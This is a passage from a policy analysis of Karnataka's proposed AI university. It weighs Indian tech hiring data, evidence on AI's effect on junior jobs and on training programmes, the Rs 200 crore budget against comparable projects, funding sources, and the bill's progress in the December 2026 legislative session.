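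Neeti Sharma, the head of TeamLease Digital, described the same pattern to Business Standard, saying companies were laying off more people than they replaced, particularly those with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. She said AI was reducing the routine work in these jobs. If she is right, new graduates are not always the first to lose their jobs, and many of the people who most need retraining are experienced workers.

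### Hiring at the global capability centres

Bengaluru's global capability centres (GCCs) are the employers Shivakumar most wants to please. Across India, GCCs have been hiring much faster than the software companies. Business Today's *India's Global Capability Centre hiring boom scales new peak* (2026) put GCC hiring at a record 5.1 lakh jobs.

After the boom, Quess found that GCCs' demand for technology staff fell 3.5 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the share of that demand for AI, data and cybersecurity specialists rose from 25.8 to 30.3 per cent (Makhana Mornings' *GCC hiring demand cools, but specialist skills gain ground* (2026)). These figures imply that demand for these specialists grew by about 13 per cent and demand for other technology staff fell by about 9 per cent.

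Few of these jobs are open to beginners. A survey by the recruitment company Taggd and the Confederation of Indian Industry found that freshers would make up 16 per cent of GCC hiring in 2026–27 (Prokerala's *52 pc of India's GCCs eye workforce expansion in FY27* (2026)). People with four to 12 years' experience accounted for 56 per cent of demand from April to June, according to Quess figures in ANI's *India GCCs Shift to Reskilling as AI Talent Gap Widens to 40%* (2026).

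In the same quarter, Quess measured a gap of 36 to 40 per cent between GCCs' demand for AI and data staff and the supply. GCCs responded partly by retraining their own engineers, who already knew the companies' systems. This gives them less reason to hire newly certified outsiders. Business Standard's *Indian GCCs turn to AI upskilling, reskilling in bid to be 'future-proof'* (2026) also reported that automation was removing many of the centres' lowest-level jobs.

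People usually join a GCC from another employer. Software services companies supply 41 per cent of the staff that GCCs hire from outside, according to the Taggd survey. If those companies train fewer freshers now, GCCs will have fewer experienced people to recruit in five years. Industry experts gave a similar warning in CNA's *India's IT industry grapples with developing future talent* (2026). All these hiring figures are national, and nobody appears to have published the same breakdown for Bengaluru.

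### How much of the slowdown is due to AI

India as a whole has few jobs that AI could do, ranking 123rd of 149 countries for exposure. But its software and back-office industry, which employs about 54 lakh people, has a disproportionate share of them, according to *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026). An effect too small to show up in national employment figures could therefore be large in Bengaluru.

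The most detailed Indian survey, *AI and Jobs*, found a modest effect. The Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a Delhi research institute, surveyed 651 software firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. Firms reported a small slowdown in hiring, mostly at entry level. Demand grew fastest for the technical occupations most exposed to AI, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were simply replacing those workers.

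The researchers said the slowdown matched wider trends since the pandemic and that AI alone could not explain it (The Morung Express' *India’s IT sector successfully navigates GenAI transition*). The timing fits this view, because fresher hiring began to fall from its 2021–22 peak before AI could write much useful code.

The survey has two weaknesses. It was supported by OpenAI, which sells AI technology (Rediff's *AI adoption leading to moderation in entry-level hiring* (2026)), and it relies on managers' own accounts, with no comparison group of firms that did not use AI. Coding tools have improved a great deal since January 2026, so the effect may be larger now. The central government's January 2026 Economic Survey similarly found no large-scale job losses so far but warned against complacency (Storyboard18's *AI has yet to trigger mass job losses, says Economic Survey 2025-26* (2026)).

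American studies have better data and find more harm to young workers. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the US government's monthly household survey up to September 2026. It takes the change in young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs, minus the change in other jobs, and then subtracts the same difference for older workers:

(young, exposed − young, other) − (older, exposed − older, other)

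The second subtraction removes anything that affected exposed occupations at every age, such as a general fall in demand for software. The result was −0.127, a relative decline of roughly an eighth. The absolute number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed, but it fell relative to other groups.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that an earlier study of payroll records found a similar relative fall of 16 per cent for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. It also cites evidence that firms adopting AI mainly slowed their hiring of juniors rather than dismissing them. The main objection, which it also gives, is that young people always suffer most when companies hire less, whatever the reason. Comparing young people in exposed jobs with those in other jobs partly answers this, but the software industry may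 have cut back harder than others after over-hiring in the pandemic.

The effect could be larger in India than in the United States, because Indian companies sell much of the routine programming and testing that AI now does well. It could also be smaller, because junior workers in India are paid less, so companies save less by replacing them. AI has probably contributed to weak junior hiring in India, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

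### Fewer juniors or more AI builders

Some people expect AI to reduce the need for junior programmers. BCG studied over 35 client accounts for the NITI Aayog roadmap and estimated that AI makes software development 10 to 20 per cent more productive overall, and up to 60 per cent for simple applications. Companies assign testing, documentation and routine coding to beginners. If clients want the same amount of software, companies need fewer beginners to produce it. In the roadmap's worst case, India's technology workforce falls from 75–80 lakh in 2023 to 60 lakh by 2031.

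The opposing argument is that clients order more software when it is cheaper, and that people are needed to build, check and run the AI systems. The roadmap's best case is 1 crore technology workers by 2031. Sharma told Business Standard that hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16 per cent a year while total IT hiring fell by 3 per cent. In a survey that Kannada Prabha covered on 3 December 2026, employers in India expected AI and machine learning specialists to be among the jobs that would grow most, and data entry clerks and administrative assistants to be among those that would shrink.

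Pay figures support the second argument for people with deep skills. Generative AI engineers with up to two years' experience earn a median of Rs 13.2 lakh a year at GCCs, according to TeamLease Digital's figures in Prokerala's *Nearly 44 pc of India's GCCs now own platforms, AI outcomes* (2026). Starting salaries in core AI roles are 2.5 to 3 times those in AI support roles. In its September report, TeamLease identified 16 especially well-paid roles, none of them support roles.

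Both arguments can be correct, because companies can hire more specialists while needing fewer beginners for routine work. The Indian data roughly fit this pattern, which affects each kind of programme differently.

Employers mainly value short certificates in people who already have a profession, since 63 per cent of firms in the ICRIER survey wanted more people who combined knowledge of a field with AI or data skills. British data also give certificates some support. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) found that, among about 11 million job postings from 2018 to 2024, demand for AI roles grew by 21 per cent while degree requirements for them fell by 15 per cent. But employers who drop the degree requirement still want proof of skill, which a candidate with two years' experience can provide more easily than one with a 50-hour course.

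AI degrees fit the growing demand for people who can build AI systems, but they would also have to replace some of the practice that junior jobs used to provide. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) points out that routine tasks taught beginners the judgment they needed as seniors, and suggests that companies could redesign first jobs around checking and correcting AI output. It is unclear whether companies will do that or just hire fewer juniors. KAIU could give students the same practice through long supervised projects, which are easier to offer at a university than in a short course.

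The case for doctorates is the strongest, though they involve the fewest people. India produces so few AI PhDs that 50 more a year would raise its annual output by at least a tenth. Some of those graduates could teach, which would ease the staff shortage that limits every other programme.

### Evidence on short courses

No rigorous evaluation of a short AI course in India seems to exist, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of training. *Learning and Earning* (Maitra and Mani, 2017) reports a randomised trial of a subsidised six-month tailoring course for women in poor districts of Delhi. Six months after the course, women in the programme were six percentage points more likely to have work than those in the comparison group. They also earned about 150 per cent more a month, though from a very low starting point. The gains lasted at least 18 months.

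The average course has a smaller effect. McKenzie (2017), in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?*, reviewed randomised trials of vocational training and found that it raised employment by about 2.3 percentage points. For every 100 people offered training, two or three found a job they would not otherwise have had.

Some American programmes have done much better, including one that trains people for IT support. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reports lasting earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent. These programmes screened applicants, taught skills that particular local employers wanted and helped trainees find jobs. Karnataka could copy this approach, but it would be difficult to screen two lakh people and help them individually.

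Many people also never finish large online courses. The Future Ready Talent programme, which the industry runs with Microsoft, enrolled 18.6 lakh Indian undergraduates in virtual internships, and NITI Aayog reports that completion rates remain low.

### What 200,000 trainees might gain

The closest Indian comparison in size is the Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana, the central government's main scheme for short job-oriented courses. According to official figures, a little over 40 per cent of certified trainees in its first three phases found jobs. If all two lakh people in Karnataka's plan finished their courses and 40 per cent found work, the state could report 80,000 placements.

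Most of those people would have found work without the course. The table applies the effects from the two studies of developing countries to the same 80,000.

| Effect of the course on employment | Extra people in work | Placed, but would have found work anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 percentage points (McKenzie's average) | 4,600 | 75,400 |
| 6 percentage points (the Delhi trial) | 12,000 | 68,000 |

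The placement rate and the effects come from different programmes, so the result is only a rough guide. AI courses could do better than tailoring courses if employers really are short of staff, or worse if many trainees already have jobs.

The calculation also leaves out other jobseekers. If a trainee gets a job that another applicant would have taken, total employment does not rise. This risk is serious where there are few openings. Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *India's Jobs in Transition* that most of India's employment growth since 2018 was in farm self-employment and low-skilled work.

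A much higher placement rate would not prove that the training leads to jobs. NITI Aayog reports that a Singapore scheme placed 95 per cent of its trainees, a rate that would mean 1.9 lakh people in Karnataka. But the scheme trained just over 200 engineers, who find jobs easily anyway. *AI and the vanishing first job* (Pokharna, 2026) cites an official survey showing that unemployment even among Indian graduates is 11.2 per cent, so about 89 per cent of those who want work have some. More than 45 per cent of employed graduates are overqualified for their jobs, so for them it is more useful to ask whether a course leads to better work.

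A cheap course can be worth funding even if its effect is small. The state's NIPUNA scheme has Rs 300 crore and aims to train over five lakh people in a year, according to Dinamalar. That allows at most Rs 6,000 per person, or Rs 120 crore for two lakh people. Each additional person in work would cost the state about Rs 1 lakh if the Delhi result applied and Rs 2.6 lakh if McKenzie's average did. Either would be reasonable value for a lasting job with a decent salary. But a Rs 6,000 course is unlikely to be as thorough as the six-month course in Delhi, so the lower estimate of 4,600 extra jobs is safer for planning.

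## December 2026: the bill, the money and the steps left before opening

In August 2026 the Karnataka government planned to bring a draft bill for KAIU to the legislature's winter session and to acquire 100 acres of land, Madhyamam reported. The cabinet approved the bill on 2 December, the day the session opened, so it is on schedule so far. The land acquisition has made no visible progress, and the government does not seem to have named a site. The reported budget of Rs 200 crore is far too small for the six campuses the state described in July, so KAIU will have to start on a much smaller scale or find most of its money elsewhere.

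### What the cabinet approved

Ministers also dealt with two subjects more divisive than the university. According to Prabhasakshi, they approved a bill setting legal penalties for insulting Kannada culture or the state anthem, and considered a draft to withdraw the state's law against religious conversions.

The cabinet agreed to the KAIU bill, the Rs 200 crore and a phased plan. Hindustan Times listed the plan's five sources of money as government support, industry partnerships, CSR contributions, philanthropy and research sponsorship. The newspaper described a bill to "establish" the university, which suggests a separate act rather than a new clause in the Karnataka State Universities Act.

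The bill's text does not seem to be public yet. Karnataka normally prints a bill when a minister introduces it, so the text could appear at any time before the session ends. Several of the bill's clauses will determine what kind of institution KAIU becomes.

The choice of chancellor could affect whether the bill becomes law, because the Governor has to sign it and may resist losing the post. In 2024 the cabinet wanted to make the Chief Minister chancellor of the state's rural development university, and it may want the same for KAIU. A separate act can also give the post to someone outside state politics. The Chief Justice of India, for example, is chancellor of the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru, which Karnataka created by its own act in 1986.

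The governing body matters more from day to day. In July Shivakumar told company executives to "take the lead" in the university, and the number of seats the bill gives them will show how seriously he meant it. A few industry members could keep the courses current, but a majority could choose the vice-chancellor and approve contracts for computing equipment, possibly with their own companies. The act should at least make members declare such interests and stay out of those votes.

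The bill also has to define the university's powers. If KAIU can affiliate colleges, it could take over AI courses at existing engineering colleges and have thousands of students within a year or two. It would then spend much of its time running examinations, as VTU does, and add little to what those colleges already teach. A university that teaches only its own students would grow more slowly but have more reason to hire researchers.

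If KAIU's board can set its own fees, it could charge enough to cover the university's costs, but those fees might exclude the rural students Shivakumar says he wants to reach. If the finance department has to approve every post, KAIU will face the same delays in hiring as the state's other universities.

As a state university, KAIU would have to reserve student places under the state's caste quotas. The government may also want to reserve places for people from Karnataka. In 2020 the legislature set aside 25 per cent of places at the National Law School for local students, but the Karnataka High Court struck the change down within months, partly because the school's own act left such decisions to its executive council. A local quota at KAIU would be safer if it were written into the university's original act. None of these clauses could exempt the university from UGC standards.

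### What Rs 200 crore might cover

It is unclear whether Rs 200 crore is the full cost, the cost of the first phase or the state's share, or how many years the state would take to spend it. The full cost is the least likely, because Angel One reported plans for five regional campuses as well as the main one, and an equal split would leave about Rs 33 crore for each of the six.

The other two readings are plausible. The government plans to build in phases, so the cabinet may have approved only the first. Cabinets also usually approve only what the state will spend, so the approved amount may leave out what the state hopes companies will give.

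If Rs 200 crore is the state's share, two cabinet decisions from February 2025 suggest that KAIU would cost roughly Rs 280 crore or Rs 570 crore in total. Construction World's *Karnataka Cabinet Approves Infra Projects and IIIT-B Funding* reports that the cabinet agreed to pay 35 per cent of an expansion of the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore (IIIT-B), a share that gives the higher figure. The cabinet also approved a Rs 70.8 crore semiconductor laboratory. The state's part of that appears to be Rs 50.3 crore, or 71 per cent, which gives the lower figure. (Construction World printed the state's part as Rs 503.3 billion, evidently a slip for million.)

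### How far the money would go

IIIT-B is the best local comparison because it teaches computing in the same city and relies on the same mix of state and company money. Its expansion will cost Rs 817 crore. The state promised Rs 285 crore, with Rs 25 crore in the first year and about Rs 37 crore a year over the next seven.

| Project | What the money is for | Total cost | Public money | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
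| KAIU | New university, with 100 acres in Bengaluru and five regional campuses | Not known | Rs 200 crore, if this is the state's share | Not known |
| IIIT-B | Expansion of an existing institute | Rs 817 crore | Rs 285 crore from the state | About eight years |
| NIELIT, Amaravati | New 8.5-acre campus for quantum computing and AI | Rs 730.7 crore | Full cost, if the central government agrees | Five years |

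KAIU's Rs 200 crore is less than a quarter of the cost of expanding IIIT-B, and only 70 per cent of what the state alone is giving that institute, which already has buildings, professors and students. IIIT-B may be paying for expensive laboratories or hostels that KAIU would not build at first. But a new university has to pay for many things that an established one already owns, so the comparison probably understates KAIU's needs.

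Land could use up the whole Rs 200 crore budget. Under India's 2013 land acquisition law, the state would pay twice the land's market value, so 100 acres with a market price of Rs 1 crore an acre would cost Rs 200 crore. That price is plausible near Bengaluru. The state can avoid most of this cost by using land it already owns, and the budget makes more sense if that is the plan.

Computing equipment would be easier to afford. The 50 AI laboratories planned for government colleges are a useful guide to what equipment for basic teaching would cost. The central government's AI mission will give each laboratory Rs 68.98 lakh over three years, in addition to the state's Rs 10 crore for the whole programme, according to Angel One's *Karnataka Government Clears 50 AI Laboratories for Government Colleges Under AI Mission*. The total is about Rs 89 lakh (roughly $105,000) per laboratory, so KAIU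 could put one on each of its six campuses for a little over Rs 5 crore.

Research needs much more powerful machines. A server with eight of the chips that companies use to train language models has sold for roughly $300,000 to $400,000 in recent years, or Rs 2.5 crore to Rs 3.4 crore. Ten servers would cost Rs 25 crore to Rs 34 crore before electricity and cooling, and they would be out of date within about five years. KAIU could rent chips through the central government's AI mission, which in 2025 offered them to researchers at a subsidised rate of about Rs 65 per chip per hour. Renting 80 chips, the number in ten servers, would cost about Rs 4.6 crore a year at that rate. Renting is the better choice for a new university, provided the subsidy continues and the chips are available.

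Salaries are the largest cost in the long run. Suppose KAIU employs 100 permanent teachers at an average of Rs 20 lakh a year. They would cost Rs 20 crore a year, so Rs 200 crore would pay them for ten years and leave nothing for buildings, equipment or other staff. If teachers' pay were half of all running costs, the university would need Rs 40 crore a year. With 2,000 students, the state, donors or families would have to pay Rs 2 lakh per student each year.

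The sum is therefore enough for a modest first phase, such as renovating or renting a building in Bengaluru, equipping it and paying a small faculty for several years. It would not also cover five regional campuses, unless these were little more than rooms in existing universities.

### Where the rest might come from

The state is the only one of the five sources that could pay permanent staff indefinitely, but it has not yet clearly committed the money. Karnataka's 2026–27 budget came before the plan, so the government would need a supplementary vote in the legislature to spend much on KAIU before April 2027. The next budget, probably due in March, will be a better test of the government's intentions than the cabinet's decision.

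State money may be tight. Before the session, Kannada Prabha questioned whether the government would accept new proposals for northern Karnataka, given its limited finances and concern that it had not kept earlier promises. Three of KAIU's five regional campuses would be in the north. They are the part of the plan most likely to be delayed, because Bengaluru will come first and the next phases have no known funding.

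Corporate social responsibility (CSR) spending is the most obvious source of company money. The law requires large companies to spend at least 2 per cent of their average profits on CSR, Bengaluru has many such companies, and education is one of the most popular causes. But a CSR project can last at most four financial years, including the one in which it starts, and companies may not use CSR money to build an endowment. A company could pay for a laboratory or three years of scholarships, but CSR is a poor way to fund a professor's salary for 25 years.

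KAIU would also have to compete for these donations. IIIT-B is supposed to raise the remaining Rs 532 crore for its expansion through CSR, probably mostly from the same technology companies, and it has a track record and graduates working at those companies. Shivakumar has separately asked companies to adopt government schools.

Industry partnerships can provide things that a new university finds hard to buy, such as instructors, internships and real problems for students to work on. Companies often contribute software or computing time rather than cash. These gifts are useful, but the state should not count them at list price when it adds up KAIU's funding, because the university cannot use them to pay running costs such as electricity.

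Donations are unpredictable but could be very large. In 2022 two couples, Susmita and Subroto Bagchi and Radha and NS Parthasarathy, promised the Indian Institute of Science Rs 425 crore for a hospital and medical school. That is more than twice KAIU's reported budget. But the institute was over a century old, and donors are usually slower to trust an institution without professors or students. Kris Gopalakrishnan, who chairs the consultation committee, has given heavily to research and knows other wealthy donors, so he may be more valuable to KAIU as a fundraiser than as a planner.

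Research sponsorship will come last. Companies and government agencies pay particular researchers for particular projects, so KAIU cannot earn much of this money until it has hired researchers they want to sponsor. Most of the money also goes to the project itself. A sponsor may pay for a doctoral student and some equipment, but KAIU will need other funding for the library and first-year teaching.

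This mix could work if the state pays for the permanent staff and outside funders pay for buildings, scholarships and projects. If the state instead built the campus and left companies to cover salaries, KAIU could have to stop hiring after one bad year for the software industry.

### The bill in the legislature

The winter session has nine working days and ends on 11 December, according to Star of Mysore's *9-day Winter Session begins at Belagavi* (2026). The legislature meets in Bengaluru for most of the year but holds this session in Belagavi, one of the five cities that would get a regional campus.

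The KAIU bill was probably not among the five bills that ministers introduced in the Assembly on the first day, since the cabinet approved it only that day. Srinivas Rao (2026) reported in the newspaper Kannada Prabha that the five included measures on electoral rolls for local councils, deadlines for town plans and the hiring of apprentices.

On Sunday 6 December the Legislative Council's chairman, Saleem Ahmed, said three bills had passed and many more were to come. Webindia123's *Karnataka legislative session in full swing, three bills passed so far* (2026) does not name the three bills. There seem to be no reports that a minister has introduced the KAIU bill or that either house has passed it.

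That left five working days. Karnataka can pass a bill that quickly, as it did in December 2025. If the KAIU bill misses the deadline, it will have to wait for the next session, probably early in 2027. The government could instead ask the Governor to issue an ordinance, a temporary law made while the legislature is not meeting, but that would be hard to justify for a university with no site or staff.

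The opposition does not appear to have objected to the bill. Prokerala's *Karnataka winter session begins in Belagavi tomorrow, oppn gears up to target govt* (2026) listed the disputes likely to dominate the session, including health workers' pay, sugarcane prices, caste quotas and the conversion law, but not the university. The BJP and its ally, the Janata Dal (Secular), had agreed to work together against the government, but it is easier to criticise on those issues than on the university.

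This lack of controversy should help the bill pass, but it also makes careful scrutiny less likely. In the last days of a session, legislators may spend only minutes on a bill that nobody opposes. The legislature accepted far too low a cost estimate for the seven district universities, so KAIU's financial memorandum deserves closer attention. It should separate construction costs from yearly running costs and state how much of each the government will pay.

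The opposition BJP asked for time to debate the problems of northern Karnataka, and Shivakumar told reporters he would allow more, according to Webindia123. Members from Kalaburagi, Belagavi or Dharwad could use that debate to ask when their campuses will open and who will pay for them. The government does not seem to have answered either question.

### From an act to the first students

| Step | Position on 6 December 2026 |
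|---|---|
| Cabinet approval of the bill | Done on 2 December |
| Introduction in the legislature | No report of it |
| Passage by both houses | Not done; session ends on 11 December |
| Governor's assent | Not done |
| State money | Rs 200 crore reported; no budget provision known |
| Land | 100 acres planned; no site named |
| Vice-chancellor | Not appointed |
| Teachers | No approved posts known |
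| UGC listing | Can follow only after the act |
| First admissions | No date |

The state can do several of these things at once, but it should appoint the vice-chancellor first, because that person will have to hire the professors and design the courses. Waiting for the land would be a mistake, because a small university can teach in borrowed rooms for years. NIELIT planned to start that way in Andhra Pradesh.

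Acquiring private land would be slow even with enough money. The state has to notify the owners, hear their objections and settle compensation, and owners often go to court for more. Kannada Prabha reported in October that the state's planned university for tribal communities already has a named site, at Challakere. Land costs much more in Bengaluru than in Challakere, which is probably one reason KAIU still has no site.

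Hiring professors will be harder than finding rooms. Under the UGC's 2018 pay scales, an assistant professor starts on basic pay of Rs 57,700 a month, or roughly Rs 13 lakh a year with allowances. A generative AI engineer with up to two years' experience earns about the same at a global capability centre, usually without spending five years on a doctorate. Industry pay then rises faster with seniority. KAIU could offer things that companies often do not, such as freedom to choose research topics and permission to consult for industry. The act could also let donors add to professors' salaries.

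Caste quotas could also delay recruitment. The government said in June that it had settled the quota dispute holding up its hiring, but Prokerala still listed the issue among likely disputes for December. If the dispute reopens, KAIU's first appointments could stall along with other government hiring.

Recognition should be simpler, because KAIU can use an existing degree title such as Bachelor of Technology. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that universities can start technical courses without prior approval from the All India Council for Technical Education, which regulates engineering colleges, so KAIU would not need it.

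Karnataka could admit a few master's or doctoral students in the second half of 2027 if the bill passes this month, the Governor signs it promptly and the state appoints a vice-chancellor by spring. It would be unusual for all three to happen on time. Local elections could cause further delay, because election rules restrict new government announcements during a campaign. Rao reported that the rural development minister, Eshwar Khandre, has said the elections are likely in January 2027. A first intake in 2028 is more realistic, and the main campus would take several years longer.

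Karnataka could open the university faster by upgrading a strong computing department at one of its public universities. Kerala did something similar in 2020, when it created its digital university by upgrading a state institute that already had teachers, students and buildings. Rs 200 crore would go much further at an existing department than on empty land. The government has not proposed this, perhaps because an upgraded department would look less impressive than a new 100-acre campus.
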